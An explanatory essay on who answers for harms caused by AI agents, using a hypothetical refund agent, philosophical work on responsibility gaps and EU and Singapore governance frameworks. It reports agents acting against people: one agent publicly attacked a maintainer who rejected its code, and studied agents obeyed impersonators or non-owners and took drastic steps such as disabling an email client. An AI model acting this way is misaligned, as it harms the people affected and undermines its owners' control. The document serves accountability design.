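If the refund agent can't deserve blame for the 200 bad refunds, one of the people around it may, most obviously the manager who left a clause ambiguous. But suppose the manager had written the clause clearly, the developer had tested the new model before releasing it, and the reviewer had checked as many payments as anyone could in the time. The agent still pays the refunds, because the new model and an unusual batch of claims together produce an error nobody had seen before. The marketplace seller has lost money, and nobody seems to have done anything wrong.

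Philosophers disagree about whether such a responsibility gap can occur, and whether it would be a problem if it did. A retailer that is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible will treat preventable losses as bad luck. If it insists that somebody always is, it may look for a culprit when there isn't one, and will probably blame the weekend reviewer.

### The argument from lost control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how we treat ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, even unwritten ones, tell users what a thing will do, and this gives them control over it. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

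1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Machines that learn while they operate change the rules they act on, so their manufacturers and operators can't predict or sufficiently control everything they do.
3. So manufacturers and operators are not responsible for some of what these machines do.
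4. Nobody else has enough control over those actions either.
5. So nobody is responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best achievable, but the system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

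Sparrow's paper on killer robots uses similar reasoning to argue against deploying them at all. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say that a weapon that chooses its own targets was bound to make choices they didn't foresee. The commander who sent it can say much the same, and Sparrow also rules out holding the weapon itself responsible. He compares the case to the use of child soldiers, who act on their own but aren't fully responsible for what they do. Because he holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

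*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do, because the user's prompt is only one of many influences. The developer's instructions, tool results, other agents and text planted by outsiders also affect its behaviour. This is a better reason for premise 2 than the one Matthias gives, because the model inside an agent often doesn't learn from the claims it handles. It stays the same until the developer releases a new version, but its behaviour can still surprise everyone.

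The weakest step is from premise 2 to premise 3, because "predict" can mean two things. The retailer can't predict which claims the agent will get wrong, but if tests show an error rate of 1%, it can predict about 10 wrong decisions a day, or 3,650 a year. Matthias considers this objection in a footnote, where he writes that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. We certainly can't tell from that figure who caused a given error, but it is highly relevant to anyone deciding whether to switch the elevator on. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers, and much of the later criticism of his argument expands on that concession.

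### One failure, four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has conflated four problems. The first is the culpability gap Matthias described, in which nobody is blameworthy. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer answer each other's questions about why something happened, as when a doctor can't explain a computer's diagnosis to a patient. A public accountability gap opens when a public body can't explain its decisions to a forum in Bovens's sense. An active responsibility gap, which concerns the future, opens when people don't know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

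Suppose a city uses a version of the refund agent to decide appeals against parking fines. The parking department tests the agent on 2,000 old appeals and has a clerk check a sample of its decisions every week. One week the agent wrongly rejects 200 appeals from disabled drivers because it misreads permits photographed through a certain kind of tinted windscreen. Nobody foresaw this error, and it would be unfair to say that somebody should have.

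There is nobody to blame here, so the culpability gap is open. The moral accountability gap is open too, at least at first, because the clerk who phones a driver back can't tell her why she lost. But the public accountability gap is closed if the director of parking has to take the test results and the agent's records to a city council committee that can order changes. That gap would open if the supplier refused to release the records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors in US welfare systems who could not or would not disclose the reasons for their systems' mistakes. There is no active responsibility gap, because the department's staff knew what they had to do and did it.

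Now suppose the department skipped the tests because everyone assumed the supplier had run them. This creates an active responsibility gap, but there is probably no culpability gap, because somebody should have asked. When a company neglects its duties, someone is usually to blame. A junior employee would be an exception if they had never learned that testing was their job and had no reason to suspect it.

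In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI creates accountability and active responsibility gaps but no culpability gap. This seems right as a guess about most real failures, because departments probably skip a test more often than they run every reasonable test and still have a failure because of a windscreen.

### Many hands and the wish for a culprit

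The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in government in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, all the work of different people. Nissenbaum feared that such arrangements would hide who was accountable, but she did not think that they left nobody accountable.

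*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. That fits the refund agent, which depends on a developer, a manager, a reviewer and possibly several suppliers. It doesn't fit every case, since one engineer could design, build and run an unpredictable machine alone. But companies rarely work like that, and in them it will usually be hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from the machine and how much from the organisation.

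Having nobody to blame also differs from not knowing whom to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. On Monday morning, the retailer doesn't know whom to blame because nobody has checked when the model changed. Good records might settle that by Tuesday, but they wouldn't help in the windscreen case, where there is nobody to blame.

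People may want a culprit anyway. John Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" in 2016 for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. A disabled driver who has lost her appeal may be angry with the city, and an inquiry that finds no fault doesn't end her anger. She may instead direct it at whoever is nearest.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants still held developers causally responsible when an AI played a leading part in causing the harm. Adding a developer to the story hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the human user. They judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored safety evaluations for profit or had never run any. Ordinary people, then, don't seem to struggle to find a human to hold responsible. But both developers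 had behaved badly, so the results don't show whether participants would have excused a careful one, which is the case where a retribution gap would be dangerous.

### Whether careful people can leave a gap

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, for example by not sending it, even if they don't choose its targets. The retailer's head of customer operations had similar control, since she could have switched the refund agent off for the weekend or capped its payments at $50. This control is real but crude, and having it isn't enough to make her blameworthy. Parents control whether a teenager gets the car keys, but we blame them for a crash only if they had some reason to expect one.

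Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He challenges the idea that such gaps arise with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She could not have predicted the accident in detail, but she is plainly to blame, and would be more so if she had known the risk was high or wanted someone to get hurt.

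It would be absurd to say that autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, so believers in responsibility gaps have to say that it excuses only careful ones. But then they have to explain what autonomy adds, because we already don't blame a careful engineer if an ordinary bridge she built collapses for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Königs asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to cause damage, but that is blameless because the machine was autonomous. He thinks nobody has yet supplied one.

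The windscreen case doesn't meet this challenge. The parking department is blameless because it took reasonable care, and it would be just as blameless if an ordinary barcode scanner had failed in the same way. Himmelreich's definition of a gap suggests asking whether a human clerk would have been to blame for the same 200 rejections, but Königs rightly objects that the answer depends on details the definition leaves out. A clerk with a blurred photograph and no reason to look twice would have an excuse, unlike one who had seen the same blur on 50 permits that morning.

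Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. On their view, blame depends on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Putting a machine to work when its risks are unacceptable is culpable, even if nobody could foresee the particular harm.

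Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that society should reduce the total risk from a technology, minimise the risk to each person, and set a tolerance for failure as low as engineers can achieve. On their view, if a system meets that standard, nobody is to blame for the remaining accidents and nothing has gone morally wrong. This seems to be the best answer to Matthias, but it depends on being able to say which risks are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the proposal comes close to begging the question. We know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for an AI system that several companies build and adjust.

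The reply has some force for the retailer. If its human staff used to get 2% of claims wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, using the agent looks defensible. But suppose nearly all the agent's errors fall on sellers who write in Portuguese, leaving them worse off than before. A standard that covers only the average would miss this. Simpson and Müller's standard would catch it because it includes the risk to each person, provided that someone measures that risk. Until there is an accepted standard for how much measuring is enough, neither the retailer nor its critics can be sure whether it has taken reasonable care. This makes blame uncertain, which is a weaker conclusion than Matthias's.

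In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard instead argues that moral responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. We can demand explanations, repair the system, and change how we treat it. This is true, but it doesn't fully address the question of blame, because updating the city's software doesn't tell the driver who wronged her.

### Whether a gap would matter

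Königs examines two reasons to worry about responsibility gaps, if some exist: that they would encourage harmful behaviour, and that autonomous weapons would break the moral rules of war. He finds neither very troubling. He also distinguishes blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a duty to compensate someone for a loss one has caused.

That distinction weakens the worry about incentives. If the retailer has to repay sellers for every bad refund, it has a reason to prevent them whether or not anyone is to blame. But the incentive works only if the sellers notice, and someone who loses $12 on a marketplace account may never find out. An engineer on a fixed salary may also not care what the company pays. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that blame also expresses the feelings of people who have been wronged and reinforces shared norms. They argue that without a legitimate target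 for those feelings, people may come to doubt that wrongs can be understood or put right.

They probably overstate this for small harms. Few people lose faith in morality over a wrongly issued parking fine if they get their money back. The claim is more plausible for serious harms, though even then we accept many deaths in storms and accidents without a culprit. People seem to find it hard to accept a harm that has neither a culprit nor an explanation. Much of the damage attributed to culpability gaps may come from gaps in accountability, which are easier to close.

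### Volunteering to answer

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing the responsibility gap in war by having a senior commander accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compared this commitment, which would be a condition of holding the post, to a blank cheque.

Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, she is already blameworthy, and if she wasn't, her acceptance can't make her so, just as nobody becomes hateful by announcing that they deserve to be hated. Punishment has the same problem, because a criminal conviction condemns the person as well as imposing a penalty. Some offences don't require blame, but they mostly concern minor matters and carry little stigma, unlike killing people who are trying to surrender.

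Kiener proposes that people can voluntarily take on a duty to answer for harm. Someone who was involved in developing or using a system, but is not responsible for the harm it causes, can say before or after the harm occurs that they will answer for it. They then owe the injured party an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener models this on promising. A promise gives the other person authority over what you must do, since only they can release you from it. Similarly, the injured party can insist on an explanation or let the matter drop, and so gets an active part in what happens next.

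The main limit of Kiener's proposal is that accepting a duty to explain doesn't make someone guilty of anything that happened before they accepted it. Suppose the head of customer operations tells the seller, "I will answer for this," and then stops returning the seller's calls. She is to blame for breaking the duty she took on, but not for the refunds. A company that tells the public an executive has "taken responsibility" may be hoping that people will confuse accepting a duty to explain with being guilty.

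The proposal also works only for people who were involved. An intern in another department who offered to answer would insult the seller and might distract attention from someone who should have come forward. Kiener thinks that people closer to the outcome, and those whose contribution mattered more, are better placed to answer. Also, nobody may volunteer. Kiener believes that taking responsibility can be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully do so, but people often ignore obligations. He therefore proposes making the duty a condition of certain posts. He borrows from Champagne and Tonkens here, but avoids the objection to their scheme because whoever holds the post has only a duty to answer and isn't liable to blame. An owner's post at the retailer could work this way.

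### Responsibility along a chain of agents

AI agents add parties and steps. *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, a set of student slides (Giessler, 2026), summarises Luciano Floridi's 2025 argument about "responsibility evaporation". On this account, the agent caused the harm but can't hold responsibility. The user intended the goal but not the harm, the deployer set up the agent but didn't choose the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. The user, deployer and developer each bear some responsibility, but none bears enough for it to have any effect.

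The metaphor is a little misleading, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that gets thinner as more people share it. If three colleagues plan and forge a signature together, none of them gets only a third of the blame. When the people around an agent have little responsibility, it is because each of them knew and controlled little, and adding or removing other people wouldn't change that.

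Floridi earlier drew an almost opposite conclusion in *Faultless responsibility*. He argued that in networks of people and programs, steps that are harmless in themselves can combine into a wrong, and he proposed holding every contributor fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. More recently, Kiener has also argued that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many. Full responsibility without fault is hard to accept if it means blame, but more reasonable as a shared duty to repair the damage and prevent the next case.

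Some writers use "responsibility cascade" for the way responsibility passes along the steps of a workflow. Suppose the retailer replaces its refund agent with three: one reads the customer's documents, another classifies the claim, and a third pays it. A different employee approves each agent's output. The first agent misreads a date, so the second misclassifies the claim and the third pays it. Each later approver can truthfully say that their step was correct given what they received. It may be harder to find anyone who feels responsible for the payment with three human approvals than with one.

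This is more likely an active responsibility gap in the design of the workflow than the culpability gap it looks like. Nobody had a duty to check the payment against the original documents. The person who divided the work into three steps could have assigned that duty and might well be to blame for not doing so.

Chains of agents are harder to deal with when the agents belong to different people. Shapira and colleagues found that when agents trigger each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to assign clearly. They think current systems lack some of what accountability requires, including verifiable identity and reliable authentication. If a customer's agent persuades the retailer's agent to pay and the records don't show whose agent it was, the retailer can explain only its own agent's part in what happened.

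*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) tries to rule out gaps with a formula. For a harm ω, each party p gets a weight ρ(p, ω) between 0 and 1, which depends on how much the party contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. The institution takes whatever is left:

ρ_inst(ω) = 1 − Σ_p ρ(p, ω)

Suppose the refunds cost $10,000, and the developer gets a weight of 0.2, the manager 0.3 and the reviewer 0.1. The remaining 0.4, or $4,000, goes to the retailer as an institution. No part of the cost is left unassigned, but only because the weights are defined to add up to 1.

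This may be a sensible way to divide a bill, but it can't show that the retailer deserves 40% of the blame, or that blame comes in percentages. In the windscreen case, nobody could have foreseen the error, so every individual weight would be close to zero and the city would carry almost all the responsibility despite having done nothing wrong. That is an attractive rule for deciding who compensates the drivers, but it is false as a finding about who is guilty.

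### What the affected person loses

Most of this debate is about the people who might be blamed. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also considers the people affected, to whom someone should be able to answer. If the city refunds the disabled driver's fine, she may still want someone to tell her why the city didn't believe her, and to listen when she says this is the third time.

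Drawing on Coeckelbergh's later work, Giessler says this kind of exchange needs a party whom the injured person can confront, a shared language for explanations, enough time to stop and respond, and some exposure on both sides. The slides open with the case of Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called Crabby Rathbun, which then published an attack on him. He could read the accusations and reply publicly, but at first he didn't know who was running the agent, so he had no person to confront.

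Some philosophers go further and argue that people in certain roles, such as judges and doctors, owe us a human decision. A judge who sends someone to prison has to bear the moral weight of doing so. On this view, handing the decision to a machine denies the defendant a form of respect, even if the machine would reach the same verdict. It also harms the judge, who stops exercising an important part of her agency.

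The argument is persuasive for prison sentences but weak for refunds, where hardly anyone wants an employee to agonise over the decision. It also depends on the human really feeling responsible for the outcome. A judge who has 90 seconds per case and signs whatever appears on the screen gives the defendant little more than a human name on the document. Defendants also care about accuracy, and many would probably choose a machine over a judge who felt terrible about her mistakes if the machine wrongly imprisoned half as many people.

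In some cases, it may even be good that nobody is responsible. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we can welcome some of the responsibility gaps that autonomous machines create. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equally strong claims to it. Any choice leaves someone with a serious complaint, and a doctor who has to make many such choices may suffer lasting harm. Letting a machine decide could spare her that. But people at the hospital would still have chosen the machine and its criteria, and the family of the patient who died may reasonably want to question those people.

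### Which gaps an owner can close

Naming an owner works best against the active responsibility gap. If the head of customer operations knows she owns the refund agent, she knows she has to ask about testing after each model change. She also needs the authority to act on the answer.

An owner can also close the public accountability gap, if a forum exists and the owner can get the records. The city's director of parking can satisfy the council committee only if the contract obliges the supplier to hand over records of what the agent did. Because an owner can explain only what she can find out, she closes the moral accountability gap only in part. The director gives the driver somebody to ask, and under Kiener's scheme she owes the driver a reply. But if the engineers never find out why the agent misread the permits, she can truthfully say only that nobody knows, and that the agent no longer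 decides appeals that rely on photographs taken through glass.

Naming an owner can't close an existing culpability gap, because it doesn't put anyone at fault for what happened earlier. It can make future gaps less likely, since a person who neglects clear duties is easier to blame fairly than five people who each assumed that someone else was in charge. But it may make a retribution gap more dangerous, because an angry seller or an embarrassed chief executive may blame the owner even when she isn't at fault. When the retailer appoints her, it should put in writing that she must always explain the agent's failures but will face discipline only for her own.

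## Naming who answers for an agent before it runs

The retailer should appoint the refund agent's owner before the agent pays its first claim. If it waits until something has gone wrong, everyone involved will have a reason to play down their part, and whoever accepts the role will look like the culprit. Waiting also risks losing evidence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, warns that information about the events behind a serious incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost before the developer knows about the incident.

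An ownership record is a document that states who answers for an agent's outcomes and what everyone else has agreed to do. One page is enough for most agents.

### Drawing up the record

Naming owners works best when it starts from a list of outcomes, because a list of agents leaves gaps in responsibility between them. *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order far too much stock. If each agent has its own owner, the owner of the ordering agent can say that it ordered correctly on the figure it received. Someone who owns the stock level has to answer for the excess, whichever agent made the mistake.

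For the refund agent, the list might contain money paid on invalid claims, valid claims refused, and customer data sent to the wrong person. Companies easily forget the refusals, since a customer who gives up costs them nothing that month. Each outcome needs one owner, but if reducing one can increase another, the same person should own both. If the head of customer operations answered only for invalid payments, she could improve her figures by having the agent refuse more claims. Data leaks don't involve this trade-off, so the retailer's privacy officer could own them.

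The record should then list what each of the other parties will do and when. "The developer is responsible for the model" is too vague to act on. For example, the developer will give five working days' notice before it changes the model, and the weekend reviewer will check the 50 largest payments each day. With the developer's notice, the head of customer operations would have known about Thursday's new model a week earlier and could have ordered a test.

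The owner also needs the power to stop or change the agent without asking permission, because otherwise she would answer for actions she can't prevent. The record should include how she can stop it outside working hours and who else can do so when she is unavailable. The retailer should test the stop procedure once before launch, partly to find out what happens to payments already in the queue.

An agent can keep running after its owner leaves the company, and it may take months for anyone to notice that questions about it go to a closed mailbox. The retailer can prevent this with a rule that the agent stops paying claims unless a successor has accepted the post in writing by a fixed date. The successor should receive the test results and a list of known faults, since she will have to explain earlier failures too.

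A modified agent may no longer be the one its owner accepted. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies that use agents, recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a review, because a change to one agent can have cascading effects on others. A new model or tool is an obvious trigger. Even small edits to the policy instructions should count too, since the manager's ambiguous clause probably looked like a minor change of wording when he wrote it.

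### One owner or several

If the record names one person, the audit committee knows whom to call, and that person can't refer the matter to someone else, as either of two joint owners could. But the developer controls the refund agent's model, the manager controls its instructions, and the reviewer controls what happens on a Saturday afternoon. A record that shared responsibility among them would more accurately describe how the agent is controlled.

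Management advice in 2026 is divided between naming a human to answer for an agent and governing agents as a system, sometimes within one document. A report by the consultancy Accenture and the Wharton business school, covered in an article by Lichtenberg, holds that people must own the outcomes of agents' work and that leaders should assign decision rights before agents go live, which amounts to naming a human. It also recommends governing agents as a system. James Crowley, who co-wrote the report, complained to Lichtenberg that companies build "an agent here, an agent there, sometimes thousands" and never look at them as a single workforce. The report also suggests a new executive post, the chief agentic resources officer. Lichtenberg worries that in a badly designed company, one person could suddenly be responsible for a cascade of outcomes they did not foresee.

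None of this advice is based on comparing companies that named owners with companies that didn't, and Accenture sells services in this field. But some arithmetic supports Lichtenberg's worry. If the retailer came to run 400 agents, an executive who owned them all and did nothing else in a 40-hour week could spend six minutes on each. Twenty owners with 20 agents each could spend an hour on every agent and still have half the week for other work.

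The two kinds of advice conflict mainly if the owner is expected to do everything herself. One person can have the duty to answer while several have duties to act, as long as the record lists both. The owner answers for the invalid payments, and her answer may be that the developer gave no notice. Her colleagues may relax because the agent is "hers", which is another reason to write down what they have agreed to do. If a failure arises between two owners' areas, someone more senior needs to answer for how the company divided the work.

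### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with a similar problem inside companies that build models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The retailer isn't one of them, but it can use the same structure.

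Measure 8.1 of the code requires these developers to define and allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret this measure. It also covers the two neighbouring measures but concentrates on 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the text based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist.

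*Risk oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk, typically through a board committee. The retailer's overseer has a different job, which is to look at individual payments. *Risk ownership* means managing the risk itself, and it falls to the executives whose teams create it, such as a head of research. *Support and monitoring* means helping those executives and checking on them, often through a chief risk officer. *Assurance* means giving the board an independent opinion on whether all this is adequate, and internal auditors usually provide it.

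The scheme resembles the "three lines of defense", a model that companies in finance and aviation already use. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests it for AI companies because it is often unclear who in these companies is responsible for managing risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds possible reporting lines, in which the research team reports to the chief executive, while the risk team and the internal auditors report to the board or its committees. If the risk team reported to the head of research, the person it was checking could bury its findings. For the same reason, the code expects that the executive in charge of support and monitoring will not also run research or product development.

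Measure 8.2 requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ownership records often omit these resources. If the head of customer operations can't get an engineer for two days to test a new model, her duty to have it tested means little. Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, is harder to record on a form.

The study explains what the code means and does not show that companies organised this way cause less harm. Four separate people would also be a lot for one refund agent. Separating ownership from assurance is probably the part most worth copying, because otherwise the audit committee hears about the agent only from the person it may have to criticise.

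### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework fits the retailer better than the EU code because it is mainly about deployers. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that it is voluntary, but that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

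The framework shows how a company might divide duties among four groups. Senior decision makers set the goals and the permitted uses. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly try to break them. Users follow the rules and report faults. For outside suppliers, IMDA recommends contracts that state each party's obligations, and features such as separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of its actions. A company that can't get these should consider another supplier or a narrower use.

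A case study from the accountancy firm PwC Singapore comes closer to naming an owner. PwC uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms a legitimate need for the application and remains accountable for its responsible use, including proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists approve each draft. The team that built the application watches for changes to the underlying model, a job nobody had at the retailer.

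The framework is weaker than the EU code in two ways. It gives none of its four groups the job of independent assurance, and it is vague about who finally answers for an agent. It advises companies to tie each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A supervising agent can't answer to a committee, and a department can do so only through a person, so the retailer should follow these links until it reaches a named person. The framework also states that both the deploying organisation and "the humans who oversee" its agents remain accountable. A careless reader could take this to mean that the weekend reviewer must answer for the 200 refunds alongside the company.

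### An agent whose owner nobody could find

A record in the retailer's files doesn't help an outsider who has only dealt with the agent. For example, after the agent Crabby Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, he couldn't ask anyone to switch it off because its account didn't lead to a person.

The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He got an explanation, but from someone who had arranged not to face consequences. If the operator was telling the truth, they also weren't paying attention when the agent attacked him. To complete an ownership record, the operator would at least have had to decide beforehand who was responsible for reading what the agent published about real people.

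### Signed permissions

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for strangers to check who owns an agent. Its example is AgentX, a trading program that belongs to Alice. AgentX has a public identifier derived from a public key, and it signs messages with the matching private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature against the identifier, so another program can't pass itself off as AgentX without stealing the private key. Alice has her own identifier and key. A shared register, in this case a blockchain, records that she owns AgentX and that it may make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days.

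Before a trade goes through, software on the blockchain checks whether Alice has authorised it. If u is the owner, a the agent, p the permitted action and t the time, the rule is:

Authorised(u, a, p, t) ⟺ Owns(u, a) and Delegated(u, a, p, t₁, t₂) and t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and not Revoked(u, a, p, t)

The trade can go through only if Alice owns the agent, she has granted this permission and not withdrawn it, and the current time falls between the permission's start and end. Otherwise the trade fails, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

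The permission lapses after 30 days, but Alice may want to end it sooner. In the paper's example, monitoring on day 15 shows AgentX responding in 280 milliseconds instead of the usual 200, a sign that someone may have swapped its model. The agent has already submitted a $50,000 trade. Trades above $10,000 have to wait about 13 minutes, and a withdrawal of permission takes about four minutes to become final. Alice withdraws hers one minute after the trade was submitted, so the trade fails. She had just under nine minutes from submission to act, so an owner who was asleep would have needed a deputy with the same power to withdraw permission.

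The limit in this example applies to each trade, so 20 permitted trades could still move $1 million. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring can also miss a model swap if the new model behaves much like the old one.

Singapore's framework describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The limit is total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. This shows that companies can use such permissions for ordinary work, though the description includes no figures on how well the arrangement works.

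Alice's signature proves that she, or someone with her key, authorised AgentX to trade. Ramil and colleagues write that their system can also prove who is liable, although it can't make that person pay more than the money they locked up in advance. The claim about liability seems too strong, since courts decide who is liable and a signature is only evidence. The signature is even weaker evidence of who is to blame. If AgentX lost $40,000 on a permitted trade because its developer released a faulty update, every check would still succeed, even though Alice may have done nothing wrong.

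The owner's identifier can also belong to a pseudonym. If the agent Crabby Rathbun had carried such a signed permission, Shambaugh could have shown which key authorized the agent, but he might still not have known whose key it was.

### Agents that obey the wrong people

People need to be able to find an agent's owner, but the agent also has to recognise its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues studied agents that ran around the clock, each with its own email account and access to a chat server. The agents sometimes carried out instructions from people who weren't their owners, and were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners. One agent, asked to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

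These agents often asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own, and in some trials they refused to help with forged emails or resisted manipulation. According to the paper, they could carry out well-defined sub-tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so a stranger who persuaded one of them might change how it behaved later.

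The researchers were trying to break the agents and had not restricted which tools the agents could use, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how often they would happen at a careful company. Even so, the retailer shouldn't rely on its agent to identify who is in charge. A customer who writes "I am the head of customer operations, please approve this" should not gain any authority by doing so. Only the real head's authenticated account should be able to change the agent's instructions, and the payment system should check her signed permission before money moves, so that the check works even if the customer has fooled the agent.

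### A completed record for the refund agent

The names and figures below are invented. The spending limits appear only because the owner has to sign them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, model version 4.1, policy instructions version 12 |
| Owner | Maria Lindqvist, head of customer operations |
| Outcomes she owns | Money paid on invalid claims, including sellers' losses; valid claims refused |
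| Outcome owned by someone else | Customer data sent to the wrong person: Tom Reyes, privacy officer |
| Answers to | Audit committee, every quarter and within five working days of any loss above $5,000 |
| Resources | Four days of an engineer's time each month; direct access to payment records and the agent's logs |
| Developer undertakes | To give five working days' notice of any model change; to keep the old version available for 30 days; to supply logs within one working day |
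| Policy manager undertakes | To date and sign every version of the instructions and have a colleague read it first |
| Overseer undertakes | To check the 50 largest payments each day, weekends included, and pause the agent if more than two are wrong |
| Independent check | Internal audit re-examines 100 decisions a quarter and reports to the audit committee |
| Power to stop | Lindqvist, her deputy Sam Okafor or the reviewer on duty may pause the agent; only Lindqvist or Okafor may restart it; they tested the pause before launch |
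| Signed permission | At most $200 a refund and $45,000 a day; expires after 30 days unless Lindqvist renews it |
| If the agent changes | A new model, tool, permission or version of the instructions goes live only after a test on 500 old claims and Lindqvist's written acceptance |
| If the owner leaves | Okafor takes over for up to 14 days and signs a new permission; the agent then stops unless a successor has signed this record |
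| Fault | Lindqvist must explain every failure of the agent but faces discipline only for her own |

Neither spending limit would have prevented the bad weekend. If the 200 refunds cost $10,000, they averaged $50 each and came to about $5,000 a day, well below both limits. The test on old claims had a better chance of preventing it, if some of those claims depended on the ambiguous clause.

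## Deciding what the agent must refer to a person

The refund agent's ownership record caps each payment at $200, but it doesn't specify what should happen to a $350 claim, or to a $40 claim that the agent can't make sense of. Somebody has to decide which claims the agent must refer to a person, or "escalate" in engineers' terms. An agent that rarely escalates can repeat a mistake hundreds of times, but escalating every claim would save nobody any work.

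### Lending an agent authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task and also transfer authority and responsibility within clear boundaries. The retailer authorizes its agent to pay valid claims of up to $200, but not to change the refund policy. The paper also discusses transferring accountability to AI agents, but at the retailer accountability stays with the owner, Maria Lindqvist.

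How much authority to give an agent depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task, and four of them seem most useful for deciding what the agent must refer to a person.

Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. A wrong $15 refund does little harm, but if the agent could also suspend marketplace sellers for fraud, one mistake might take away someone's livelihood.

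Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action. The retailer can cancel a payment that is still in the queue, but it will struggle to get money back from a stranger's bank account. Some reversible errors still go uncorrected. The retailer can overturn a wrongful refusal in seconds, but will probably do so only if the customer complains.

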